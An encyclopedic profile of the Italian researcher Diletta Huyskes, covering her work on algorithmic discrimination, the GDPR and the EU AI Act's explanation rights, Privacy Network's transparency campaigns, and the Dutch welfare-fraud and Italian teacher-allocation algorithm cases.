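# Diletta Huyskes: Italian researcher and campaigner on automated decisions in public services

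## Who is Diletta Huyskes, and how did she come to technology ethics?

Diletta Huyskes is an Italian researcher who studies how governments use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. This practice is called automated decision-making (ADM), and the software ranges from fixed rules to machine learning. She is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Milan's Centre for Philosophy and Technology (PHILTECH) and an affiliate of the Data School at Utrecht University, according to PHILTECH's *Researchers & Society and Values (SV)*. She has also campaigned for digital rights with the association Privacy Network, written for the Italian press, published a book and co-founded a consultancy, Immanence.

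Huyskes has consistently focused on algorithmic discrimination, meaning worse treatment of a social group caused by how people designed, trained or used an automated system. She came to the subject from philosophy rather than computing. Her CV at NASP, the graduate-school network behind her later doctorate, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Milan in December 2018, with a thesis on *Nietzsche and Philosophy*, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's reading of Nietzsche. The first technology events on the CV are from 2019, when she attended an Amnesty International masterclass on the export of surveillance software in Amsterdam in October and a United Nations workshop on deepfakes in The Hague in November. She had also taken an online course on feminism and social justice that April.

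By then she was studying for a master's in the philosophy of politics and economics at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The four courses she names cover capitalism, democracy, economic ethics and political philosophy, so she seems to have turned to algorithms on her own. This led to her master's thesis, which she completed in July 2020.

In 2021 she held two posts at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento. From January to May, as a research intern, she studied how data had been collected, analysed and reused during the COVID-19 emergency. She used interviews, focus groups, documents and data analysis, and wrote a report on the main problems and some possible remedies. From July to October, as an assistant researcher in data ethics, she worked on "dataspaces" for careers, which pool personal data from education and employment. She checked them for confidentiality, data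 quality and possible discriminatory outcomes. According to PHILTECH, she also advised on digital projects proposed by the local public administration, recommending ways to build ethical requirements into their design. She then began a doctorate in sociology at Milan.

### How a classifier learns, and where gender bias gets in

Huyskes first set out her position in full in her Leiden thesis, *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* (Huyskes, 2020). The title comes from a poem by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about image-recognition systems that misread the faces of famous Black women. The thesis starts with the mechanics of automated decision-making, then turns to gender bias, and then to philosophy and law. Huyskes chose this order because she holds that philosophers cannot criticise these systems until they understand how they operate.

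She starts with a narrower definition of ADM than the one above, taken from the EU's data protection authorities: decisions by technological means without human involvement. Most of the systems she has in mind use machine learning, and she explains them through the classifier, which assigns a label to something that doesn't have one yet, as a spam filter does with email. It can be written as a function *f* that takes a list of features *x* (the words in an email, the results of a blood test) and returns a category *y* (spam, heart disease).

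The designers choose which features describe a case, which categories are available and what family of functions the system may search. A second algorithm, the learner, then uses past examples to select the function *f* that the classifier will apply to new cases. The designers' choices are consequential, but nobody writes the decision rule by hand, and the designers may not understand it afterwards.

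The learning algorithm finds correlations and doesn't need the causal process behind the data. Huyskes stresses that an organisation will often act on the output before anyone has established a cause, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a score. This matters for discrimination because a person who wants to know whether she was treated unfairly is asking a counterfactual question, for example whether the decision would have been different if she were a man, and correlations alone do not answer it.

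Bias can enter at almost any point in this process. Huyskes sorts the entry points by stage:

- **Training data.** Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked women down.
- **Choice of features.** Developers often use a proxy for the thing they want to measure, and the proxy may suit one group better than another.
- **Processing.** The system may give variables the wrong weight or ignore differences between cases. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies keep their code secret.
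- **Use of the output.** Staff may take a score as a fact when it is only an indication, or an organisation may apply a system to a purpose for which nobody built it.

Removing gender from the data does not always make a system fair. A diagnostic tool that ignores sex can give women worse medical answers, while a sentencing tool that includes it can discriminate. Huyskes distinguishes procedural fairness, which means handling every case in the same way, from outcome fairness, which concerns how results differ across groups. An employer who sets the same educational requirement for every applicant meets the procedural standard, but can still fail on outcomes if fewer members of one group have had the chance to meet the requirement. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them. Huyskes treats this as an ethical choice to be made for each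 particular setting.

She gives most weight to representation in the data. She draws on *Invisible Women* (2019), in which the British writer Caroline Criado Perez collects cases of designers treating the male body and male working life as the standard. Facial recognition makes more errors on women's faces than on men's, and its error rates for Black women are among the highest. When the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker tested an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, it reached over 20% more men than women, although its targeting was gender-neutral. Huyskes argues that, with so much data now being collected, leaving women out is a choice and cannot be blamed on a lack of material.

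She concludes that every algorithmic bias originates in a human social prejudice, but her own list does not support so strong a claim. Measurement error and the reuse of a system outside its purpose can both harm a group without anyone being prejudiced. She also makes a milder claim, that a bias always follows from somebody's choice, which fits the cases better and is enough for her argument about responsibility.

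The evidence also has a geographical gap. The thesis is about European law, but the measured harms it cites come mostly from American companies, and Huyskes acknowledges that most public cases concerned the United States and Asia. For Europe she relies on a 2019 survey by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, which found automated lie detection for travellers at EU borders, predictive policing in Belgium and Denmark, and personality screening of job applicants in Finland. These examples show that such systems were in use or on trial, but not that they discriminated.

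### Why technology is not neutral

Huyskes sees a shared assumption behind the individual cases, which she calls technological neutrality. It holds that a machine starts out as an objective instrument and that any harm arises later, from how society uses it. Her reply draws on science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people, institutions and values shape science and technology. She draws in particular on social constructivism, the view within STS that a technology's form results from choices and negotiations among social groups, not from technical necessity.

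The main support comes from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's concept of the "technical code". Several designs would work for almost any problem, so technical feasibility cannot explain why one of them was built. A social goal, often profit, decides the choice and becomes part of the finished design without being visible in it. In a classifier, such a goal enters the code through all the choices described on the previous pages (which features, which past cases, which errors to tolerate). Efficiency is not a neutral way to choose between designs either, since someone has to decide what to count.

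Huyskes then finds the same assumption in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018. Its recital 15 calls for protection that is technologically neutral and does not depend on the technique used. This step is less secure, because lawmakers who decline to write separate rules for each technique may simply want a law that does not go out of date. They need not believe that techniques are free of values. Huyskes concedes that the purpose was to regulate effects. Her practical complaint, that rules this abstract are hard to apply, holds even without the philosophical one. In 2020 nobody could be sure what the GDPR's article on automated decisions required.

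### What a feminist explanation would add

Huyskes was also dissatisfied with social constructivism, which studied how designers and interested groups shape a technology but paid little attention to the people it later affects. Feminist scholars of technology tried to correct this. Huyskes draws on the sociologists Cynthia Cockburn and Judy Wajcman, who argued that women's distance from technology is the historical result of a culture that defined technology as male. Wajcman's later theory of technofeminism, which describes how gender relations and technology shape each other, became the framework for the doctoral project Huyskes described to NASP.

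Huyskes draws on feminist theory but does not accept all of it. Some early feminist theorists treated technology as entirely patriarchal, and she thinks this let them avoid examining particular machines. Machine-learning systems change with the data they receive, so a general judgment about technology will miss what a given system does. She uses the philosopher Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, that everyone sees from a particular position, and concludes that each automated decision has to be judged by its effects on the people it concerns.

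The practical result is a "feminist explanation", which would be given after a decision, when there is something to contest. It would cover the design choices, training data and third-party interests behind the result. If a tool like Amazon's rejected a woman, a technical explanation would be that the software compares applicants with past successful candidates. The explanation Huyskes wants would also include that those candidates were mostly men, that the company chose to have the software learn from them, and what it hoped to gain. She thinks this disclosure should take priority over trade secrets where discrimination is possible.

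In her proposal, Huyskes does not settle who would write such an explanation, how much detail would be enough, or how one applicant could use facts about a whole dataset to overturn her own rejection. She leaves these questions to a feminist ethics of technology that has yet to be developed.

### Does European law give a right to explanation?

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In her thesis, Huyskes sides instead with a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who found no such right in the regulation's text.

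Wachter and her colleagues base their case on the difference between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a specific decision. Only the general kind of explanation is possible before a decision is made. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, but consent, a contract or a law can permit them. If consent or a contract permits the decision, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. A law that permits it must set suitable safeguards of its own. The article does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect the data, before any decision. Article 15 lets people ask for the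 same information, and Wachter and her colleagues think its phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future.

In 2013 the European Parliament proposed that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions cover those based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text, Article 22, kept only "solely". Huyskes emphasises this change because an organisation can try to escape Article 22 by placing a person somewhere in the process. The narrower wording did leave a gap in that specific protection, but she goes too far when she writes that systems with any human intervention are unregulated in the EU, since the GDPR's general rules on personal data also apply to them.

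Article 15 was always the weakest support for the forward-looking reading, because people can request access to their data after a decision as well as before it, so the timing doesn't require that reading. Huyskes acknowledged that the courts would have a say, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do.

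The judges answered that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the agency used. The words "actually applied" refer to a decision already made, so the GDPR does contain a right to have an automated decision explained afterwards, and the thesis and the article it follows are out of date on this point.

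It is still not the explanation Huyskes asked for. The customer learns how the agency used her own data, but may not learn whether its method works against women, or who chose the training data and why. Her right to an explanation also doesn't automatically override trade secrets. A company that invokes them must put the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The ruling concerns automated decisions as defined in Article 22, so the decision must still be based "solely" on automated processing.

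Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes further on that last point. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if the system did not decide alone. This comes close to the "predominantly" that Parliament failed to get into the GDPR. A person who is significantly affected by the decision and believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits but not critical infrastructure.

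It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed much of the high-risk regime, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision, but they did not postpone Article 86. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rule that classifies an Annex III system as high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a public body that receives a request under Article 86 can reply that its system does not yet count as high-risk, and the claimant would have to persuade a court otherwise.

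## What did she do at Privacy Network and in the Italian press?

At Privacy Network, Huyskes worked on finding out which Italian public bodies were using automated systems. A right to an explanation only helps people who know that software had a part in the decision. Privacy Network is a non-profit digital rights association that campaigns, does research and takes legal action. It is an affiliate of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups across Europe, according to EDRi's *Our Network*.

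Huyskes writes in a paper on automation in Italian government that she was active at Privacy Network from 2019 to 2024 (Huyskes, in *The Machinery of Government*). Her CV at NASP dates her post as head of advocacy from February 2020, but her speaker biography for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, gives 2019. She probably joined in 2019 and became head of advocacy a few months later.

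She coordinated the advocacy team and led its research projects and campaigns, which aimed to influence policymakers and civil society. She also spoke for the association in public. In November 2022 she gave a talk on public accountability and discrimination, *When government automate*, at the opening of an International Centre for Theoretical Physics workshop. She spoke at the Chamber of Deputies the same year.

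### The Automated Administration Observatory

Huyskes co-founded the Automated Administration Observatory (OAA), Privacy Network's project to map the algorithms that Italy's central government uses, so that citizens know about them. The team sent a freedom of information request when it suspected that a ministry or agency was using an algorithm in a public service. She later used the replies as data for her doctoral research.

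The requests rely on Legislative Decree 33 of 2013. Formisano explains in *The right to respect for private life and the requirement of transparency* that Italian law first required public bodies to publish certain information and then added "generalised civic access", a general freedom to obtain data and documents. Anyone can file a request without giving a reason, and the public body has 30 days to answer. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the applicant can ask the body's transparency officer for a review, and can take the case to an administrative court.

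A public body can refuse a request to protect public security, national security, defence, international relations, the state's financial and economic stability, criminal investigations or inspections. Huyskes objects that the list is so long that officials can make many requests fit it. Applicants usually haven't seen the documents, so they can't judge whether the danger is real. She goes too far when she writes that no verification is possible, because the decree requires a concrete harm and a court can examine the refusal. But suing over every refusal would be slow and expensive for an association that writes to many administrations.

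Several bodies gave personal data as their reason for withholding a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In a DPIA, an organisation sets out the risks of a project before it starts, and the GDPR requires one where the risk to people is likely to be high. Someone who works at the Italian Data Protection Authority told Huyskes that administrations unwilling to share the assessment often have not done one, and that they could black out any personal data. How often assessments are missing is not established, since this is one person's impression. The point about blacking out is stronger, because the decree requires partial disclosure when only part of a document is sensitive.

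When the team asked a major government agency whether a particular algorithm was active, the agency answered that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems" and would not share the information. Huyskes points out that a computer system includes software and can run many algorithms. The officials may have misunderstood the question or avoided it. Asking how the agency ranks applicants or calculates a payment, without using the word "algorithm", would have made both harder.

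The team had more success with the Ministry of Education. In 2022 it sent two requests about the algorithm that allocates teaching posts, and the ministry supplied full documentation, including the code. Huyskes calls this unprecedented in Italy, but in 2017 an administrative court in Rome had ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code behind the disputed transfers under the Buona Scuola school reform. The 2022 release was new in that no court had ordered it. Huyskes suggests that public scrutiny and the memory of past controversy may encourage openness, which is plausible, though her evidence comes from only one Italian ministry.

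Teachers kept complaining after the release. In September 2024 the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, said the algorithm would stay but that he had asked for a check for errors, according to VareseNews' *Il Ministro dell’Istruzione sull’algoritmo* (2024). Access to the code lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it doesn't oblige the ministry to correct them or to change the rules the code applies.

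Huyskes reproduces the Observatory's list of the main active systems as of 3 September 2024. She does not report how many bodies the team wrote to or how many answered, so her examples show the kinds of reply it received but not how common each was. The list also cannot measure how widespread automation is across the Italian state, because the team wrote to administrations it already suspected of using automated systems.

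### The campaign against facial recognition

Privacy Network also joined Reclaim Your Face, EDRi's campaign against biometric mass surveillance. While Huyskes was leading Privacy Network's advocacy, it responded to draft guidelines on police use of facial recognition issued by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The response lists no individual authors, so her contribution to it is unknown.

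Privacy Network wanted a ban at least until the technology could be trusted, and held that recognising people in public spaces would never be proportionate. It quoted an example from the Board in which the police wrongly flag hundreds of people even with an error rate of 0.016%. At that rate, a system that scans two million faces produces about 320 false matches. The association also cited the Board's guidelines to argue that facial recognition can reveal people's religion, their movements and whom they meet. It warned that surveillance of public spaces could weaken the right to demonstrate.

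Privacy Network also criticised the Board for concentrating on the moment of identification. The police cannot identify anyone without first building a database of faces, so Privacy Network wanted safeguards there too. It said the database should include only people who had committed major crimes, and the police should tell people when they are added. It also wanted police forces to publish their impact assessments and audits, name their vendors and inform anyone the system had identified. These demands resemble what the Observatory was asking of ministries. Privacy Network said people could obtain an unpublished impact assessment through a freedom of information request, though the Observatory's experience suggests this was optimistic.

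Privacy Network asked for a ban but also set out conditions in case there was none: a limited list of crimes, proof that ordinary methods such as video surveillance would not work, and prior permission from a judge in sensitive cases. It warned that such partial limits could leave loopholes for invasive surveillance.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is closer to the conditions than to the ban. It prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public spaces, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Supporters of the exceptions can point to cases such as an abducted child, where a few hours matter. Privacy Network would answer that such a search only works if the cameras and databases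 are already in place, and that they then cover everyone.

It had also asked for a general ban, with possible exceptions, on uses beyond identification, such as software said to read emotions from faces, arguing that expressions do not always match what a person feels. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in policing, the subject of the guidelines. Many organisations had lobbied on these points, and it isn't possible to say how much Privacy Network influenced the result.

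### Journalism and teaching

Huyskes has worked as a freelance journalist since 2018. Her CV at NASP lists *La Repubblica*, *Wired*, *Agenda Digitale* and *The Vision*, and gives her subjects as ethics, politics, technology, privacy and society. She also had a blog on Italian.Tech, the technology site of the Gedi publishing group, wrote an afterword to the book *Schiavi elettrici* ("Electric Slaves") and co-wrote a podcast on the ethics of technology. The CV does not name individual articles or describe what she argued in them.

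She was also a guest on other people's programmes. As head of advocacy, she talked to Lorusso and Mattei about the risks AI poses to human rights and how the coming AI Act would deal with them (*Diletta Huyskes interviewed on AI and human rights*). In early 2021 she organised events for Milano Digital Week, a festival of digital culture.

From 2020 she also lectured on types of bias, auditing algorithms and assessing the impact of AI systems. In May 2021 she joined the ethics side of Z-Inspection, an international group that assesses whether particular AI systems are trustworthy. Its members form a working group for each case and examine the system from legal, ethical and technical angles. This fits the case-by-case approach of her Leiden thesis.

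### Her views on the EU AI Act and Italian AI policy

Huyskes criticised the Act before it was final. In her doctoral proposal at NASP, she wrote that the remedies under discussion, including those for the future Act, were often unsystematic and rarely considered the particular case. They focused on removing bias from data or on other technical fixes, and left out the human values that go into a design. She thought this let the people involved avoid responsibility.

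The Act aims to identify risks and reduce them through requirements on quality and transparency, according to FBK Magazine's *AI Act* (2024). Its supporters can reasonably answer the charge that it ignores particular cases by pointing out that it sets duties by use, so software for allocating benefits faces stricter rules than a spam filter. The Act also requires much more than clean data. Before a public body uses most kinds of high-risk system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer and who will oversee the system.

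The Act is weaker on design. The public body makes this assessment shortly before it uses a system, and by then the developer has usually chosen the data, the categories and the goal. The Act requires developers to manage risks and consider their design choices when they prepare data, but not to explain to the public whose interests those choices served. Huyskes was still arguing for scrutiny of design in 2024, when she told Fondazione Bassetti, a foundation that studies responsible innovation, that people should pay attention to how technologies are designed because the software reproduces and amplifies existing discrimination.

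Her other criticism is of the Act's definition of AI. Most automation in Italian public bodies consists of simple formulas and coded rules, which Huyskes notes would fall outside that definition. The legislators left them out deliberately to separate AI from ordinary software, and the Act's recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Without a limit like this, a law on AI would apply to almost every spreadsheet in government.

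But people can also lose a job or a benefit because of a fixed formula. If a ministry ranks teachers by such a formula, a teacher cannot use the Act's right to an explanation, however seriously the ranking affects her. The GDPR still applies, but its Article 22 will not help her if a person had a real part in the outcome. Huyskes is right about this gap, although it is a little narrower than she suggests, since the Act can cover some rule-based systems that draw inferences from knowledge encoded by experts.

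Huyskes has criticised Italy's 2024 national AI strategy. She found plenty in it about investment and industry, but no plan for how public bodies should adopt and govern AI and no method for observing the effects on society. The strategy proposes training to address the shortage of skills in public administration, but she says the people she spoke to knew of nothing planned beyond one-off courses.

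She does not discuss Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, in that paper. The law meets one of her concerns, because it makes a human official solely responsible for any administrative decision in which AI was used and requires that people can learn how the system works. But it takes its definition of AI from the EU Act, so it has the same gap for simple formulas.

Privacy Network's main demand in Italy was for an independent AI authority to enforce the rules. It called for one in October 2024, in a joint paper with two other campaign groups (Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes (2024)). The authority would supervise AI systems on the market, monitor the bodies that certify them and work with the government on industrial policy. Working on industrial policy could weaken its independence, since a regulator that helps promote an industry has a reason to be lenient with it.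 The groups reissued the paper in February 2025 (Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes (2025)), after Huyskes had left.

Law 132 gave the main supervisory roles to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, which both answer to the prime minister's office, rather than creating the authority they wanted. The practical argument is that the two agencies already had technical staff, while a new authority would have taken time to build. But ministries use some of the systems being supervised, so government agencies will have to supervise the government's own use of them.

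In July 2026 the Community italiana per il governo aperto (2026), a forum of public bodies and civil society groups, published recommendations on AI for the national authorities. The recommendations are meant to prevent discrimination and opacity and to encourage democratic participation, but the specific proposals are about the fairness of data and algorithms, the emphasis Huyskes had objected to five years earlier.

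## What has her research on Italy and the Netherlands found?

In her doctoral thesis, *Constructing Automated Societies*, Huyskes examines which social, cultural and institutional factors shape automated decision-making in public services. She completed it at the University of Milan on 5 May 2025 under the supervision of the sociologist Alessandro Gandini. In the empirical work, she studies Dutch welfare and an Italian algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, then compares how officials in the two countries handle responsibility.

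Her first outline, *Technofeminism in practice*, in NASP's *Students Cohorts*, proposed to study the people and values involved in building an algorithm rather than its code. Social constructivists call this "following the actors". One of her models is Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod's study of the microwave oven, which started in the factories and ended in the shops. They interviewed the people who designed and built the ovens, the legislators who regulated them and the sales staff who had to persuade customers. For a welfare algorithm, the equivalents include the officials who order the software, the company that writes it and the caseworkers who act on its results.

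This approach also lets her answer two common ideas about AI, that its spread is inevitable and that it threatens human existence. She treats both as narratives, and she rejects the idea that algorithms are autonomous, because people build, buy and run them. Her cases are good evidence against inevitability, since Rotterdam gave up an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud and Italy's education ministry dropped its 2016 teacher software. They have little bearing on existential risk, because that debate concerns far more capable systems.

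### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. To catch wrong or fraudulent claims early, the tax authorities adopted a system that gave applicants a risk profile based partly on nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were hit disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

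In a later book chapter on the scandal, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) put the number of people wrongly accused at 26,000. They list this figure under the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a tax-authority register of suspected fraud that included data on nationality, "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques. But the register was separate from the risk profiling of childcare claims. The difference matters when assigning blame, because officials put people on the register, while software calculated the risk profiles.

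Software was also only part of the cause. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised an all-or-nothing approach under which parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole allowance. A risk profile could bring a family under scrutiny, but the law and the people applying it turned a minor error into a ruinous debt. This supports Huyskes's decision to study institutions, but it also means machine learning explains less of what happened.

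### Network determinism

Huyskes developed the term "network determinism" from the Dutch cases to describe institutional discrimination based on correlations and statistical patterns. The Rotterdam algorithm is one example. The chapter's account of it draws partly on her interviews with Dutch officials and experts, and on technical documents that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained.

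Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a model that would predict which welfare recipients were committing fraud. The model learned from known fraud cases and used 315 variables, including age, language skills, psychological problems, and caseworkers' opinions about how well a person coped with setbacks. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city selected roughly the highest-scoring 10 percent for investigation.

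A recipient could therefore come under investigation without having done anything suspicious, because she resembled people the city had caught before. Van Schie and colleagues point out that almost none of the variables had a direct causal link to fraud. The list did not include how much money a person had received or whether she met the legal conditions for receiving it. Among the variables they examined were these, with importance measured against age, the most influential:

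| Variable | Relative importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

The city removed sex as a variable but kept the age at which a woman first gave birth, so the model could still treat mothers differently. Huyskes had described this problem of proxies in her Leiden thesis.

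The authors conclude from such variables that the city considered fraud most likely among migrant women who had become mothers young and had more children than average. The table alone can't establish this, because relative importance measures how much a variable affects the scores, not whether it raises or lowers them. Better evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, which ran the model on anonymised data and found that a financially struggling mother from outside the Netherlands was among the highest-risk profiles.

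The chapter also argues more broadly that the prejudice predates the algorithm. Since the 1970s, Dutch governments had increasingly tied benefits to people's efforts to find work, and later debates about the "failure of multiculturalism" portrayed migrants as poorly integrated. It argues that these ideas about who deserves help passed into the model. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, puts more emphasis on how quickly technology changes, so that existing laws and rights no longer match it. The two accounts are compatible, since prejudice can do more damage through a new tool that the law does not yet control.

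The old ideas could plausibly have influenced the new scores. If investigators had mostly checked migrant mothers, the known fraud cases would include many migrant mothers, and a model trained on those cases would flag migrant mothers for investigation again. The history in the chapter makes this explanation credible, but demonstrating it would require records of whom Rotterdam investigated before 2018 and what the city found, which the chapter doesn't include.

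The paper recommends that officials examine a system's variables and the history of the service before using the system. This takes little work and doesn't require access to a finished model. It would have flagged the questions about childbirth and past partners, but a test would still have been needed to find out how they affected the scores.

Despite this intrusion, the model was little more accurate than random sampling, according to Lighthouse Reports' description of Rotterdam's own audit documents. According to the chapter's abstract, the city stopped using the algorithm in 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation, but according to the body of the chapter, the city used it only from 2018 to 2021.

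The chapter also lists seven other Dutch systems that the authors consider discriminatory, including a visa risk score that used nationality and gender. Lawyers reported that 97 percent of 397 clients whom the student finance agency had accused of fraud had a migration background. That figure covers only the lawyers' clients, not everyone the agency accused. The authors chose systems that discriminated, so the list can't show what share of Dutch government algorithms do so.

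In her thesis, Huyskes compares these techniques with eugenics and with older systems for classifying people. Eugenicists also sorted people into types and took the type as evidence of an individual's character. The chapter also draws on the historian Chelsea Schields, who describes a Dutch precedent in publicly funded research from the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean family life to single motherhood and reliance on welfare.

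The comparison with eugenics works for the method of classification but much less well for the purpose. Eugenicists believed that the traits they cared about were hereditary and wanted to control who had children, while Rotterdam was looking for overpaid benefits. "Determinism" is also a strong word for a score that led to an investigation and not directly to a penalty. It fits best where officials treat the score as proof.

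### The Buona Scuola algorithm

The Italian case involves much simpler software. Under the 2015 school reform known as Buona Scuola ("Good School"), the government gave permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers on insecure contracts. The Ministry of Education used an algorithm to place new teachers and to handle transfer requests from existing ones. In 2016 it processed 210,000 transfer requests and made mistakes that affected about 10,000 teachers, a figure from the newspaper *La Repubblica* cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Italy*. Some teachers had to move from Puglia to Milan when they should have stayed in their own region. Two teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria to Tuscany.

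This was an expert system, which applies "if/then" rules that people have written in advance (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023, *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*). Unlike the Rotterdam model, it didn't learn from data, so in principle a programmer could trace every assignment back to a rule. Teachers still couldn't find out how the ministry had reached its decisions, and their union had to go to court to get the source code.

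Engineers who then examined the code found two programming languages, one of them the dated COBOL. Huyskes quotes their description of the software as "confusing" and attributes the report to the court, but Molise Tabloid, a local news site, reports that the engineers worked at the request of the union and its lawyer. So the harshest technical judgment came from one side of the dispute, though the courts accepted that the software was seriously flawed.

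The algorithm did not cause all the long moves. The education magazine Tuttoscuola blames the shortage of posts in the South, where far more teachers wanted to work than could be placed. No software could have fixed that, but the shortage doesn't explain one of the effects Huyskes describes, that some teachers with lower scores and less experience got better placements than colleagues who ranked above them.

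She writes that the 2019 court rulings required human review. The Lazio administrative court did require it, holding that software may only assist a human decision-maker and calling full automation a "deleterious Orwellian perspective". The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more permissive and accepted algorithms for standardised procedures that leave officials no discretion, provided that people can know the rules in full. Under this approach, a ministry may automate a ranking of teachers if it can explain the ranking.

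The ministry replaced the 2016 system but continued to automate. In 2020 it introduced an algorithm for assigning substitute teachers, which is the subject of AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy’s school system*. When the algorithm filled a vacancy, it excluded the candidates who had missed out from later vacancies. A lower-ranked candidate could then get a post that an excluded one had wanted. The fault is easy to understand once someone explains the rule, but the ministry withheld part of the software when the union asked for it.

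### Institutional black-boxing

Huyskes argues that in the Buona Scuola case the institution was the black box. The term usually describes an algorithm whose calculations are too complex to follow, but that explanation doesn't fit this case. By institutional black-boxing she means that public bodies hide who decided what, even before any technical opacity arises. She draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who observed that once a machine works, people look only at its inputs and outputs and forget the choices and disputes behind it.

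The Council of State found the 2016 software so chaotic that even the judges couldn't understand it, though, so some of the opacity was technical. But somebody had commissioned, accepted and used the badly written code, so the ministry's responsibility is still in question.

Huyskes develops the idea in *The Machinery of Government*, a preprint dated 15 November 2025. She did fieldwork in Italy between 2022 and 2024, interviewing 14 people, observing seven conferences, workshops and policy meetings, and analysing official documents and replies to freedom of information requests. Her interviewees included civil servants, public-sector technologists, lawyers and people from private companies. In the abstract she names four sources of opacity: legal constraints, a lack of digital skills, dependence on private vendors and bureaucratic resistance. In the body she adds poor strategy and the avoidance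 of accountability.

The legal constraints are mainly the exceptions to Italy's freedom of information law. The lack of skills is more surprising, because it means some public bodies don't know they are using an algorithm. An interviewee at the Data Protection Authority said administrations buy a software package and may never notice the algorithm inside it. Another interviewee, who had worked for the social security agency, said the administration hires lawyers and economists rather than computer scientists.

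The shortage of skills makes agencies more dependent on vendors. According to Huyskes, companies usually propose a system to an agency, which buys it without the expertise to assess it. Because the vendor then runs the system, the agency has little reason to build expertise and is no better prepared for the next purchase. The state controls some of these vendors. In 2021 the government promised a new public company, 3-i, to pool the IT skills of three national institutes, but it was still not operating three years later.

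The resistance comes partly from fear. An interviewee at a state-controlled technology company said that the Buona Scuola rulings and press coverage had frightened administrations. A European Commission researcher described Italian public bodies as more resistant to new technology than those elsewhere in Europe. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the software, and one lawyer told Huyskes that this hides human errors.

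Independent work by the legal scholars Galetta and Pinotti supports parts of this account. They estimate that in most cases Italian administrations don't tell the people affected that they use automation. They also report that each administration has its own software, often proprietary and built by contractors. Like Huyskes, they have no count of undisclosed systems.

Not all opacity is deliberate. Some officials invoke an exception to avoid scrutiny, while others don't know that a package contains an algorithm. Huyskes recognises both cases but puts them under one term, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem is deliberate. The two cases also need different remedies. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) notes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that Italy's Law 132 requires public bodies to make their use of AI transparent and traceable. However, an agency can't disclose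 or trace a system it hasn't recognised.

### Do the refusals show secrecy?

Huyskes approached 35 people for interviews, and 21 did not take part. Many never responded, including people in ministries and agencies that she already knew were using algorithms. She calls the research "a partial failure" but also treats the lack of access as a finding. She thinks it suggests that public bodies keep these processes opaque at least partly on purpose.

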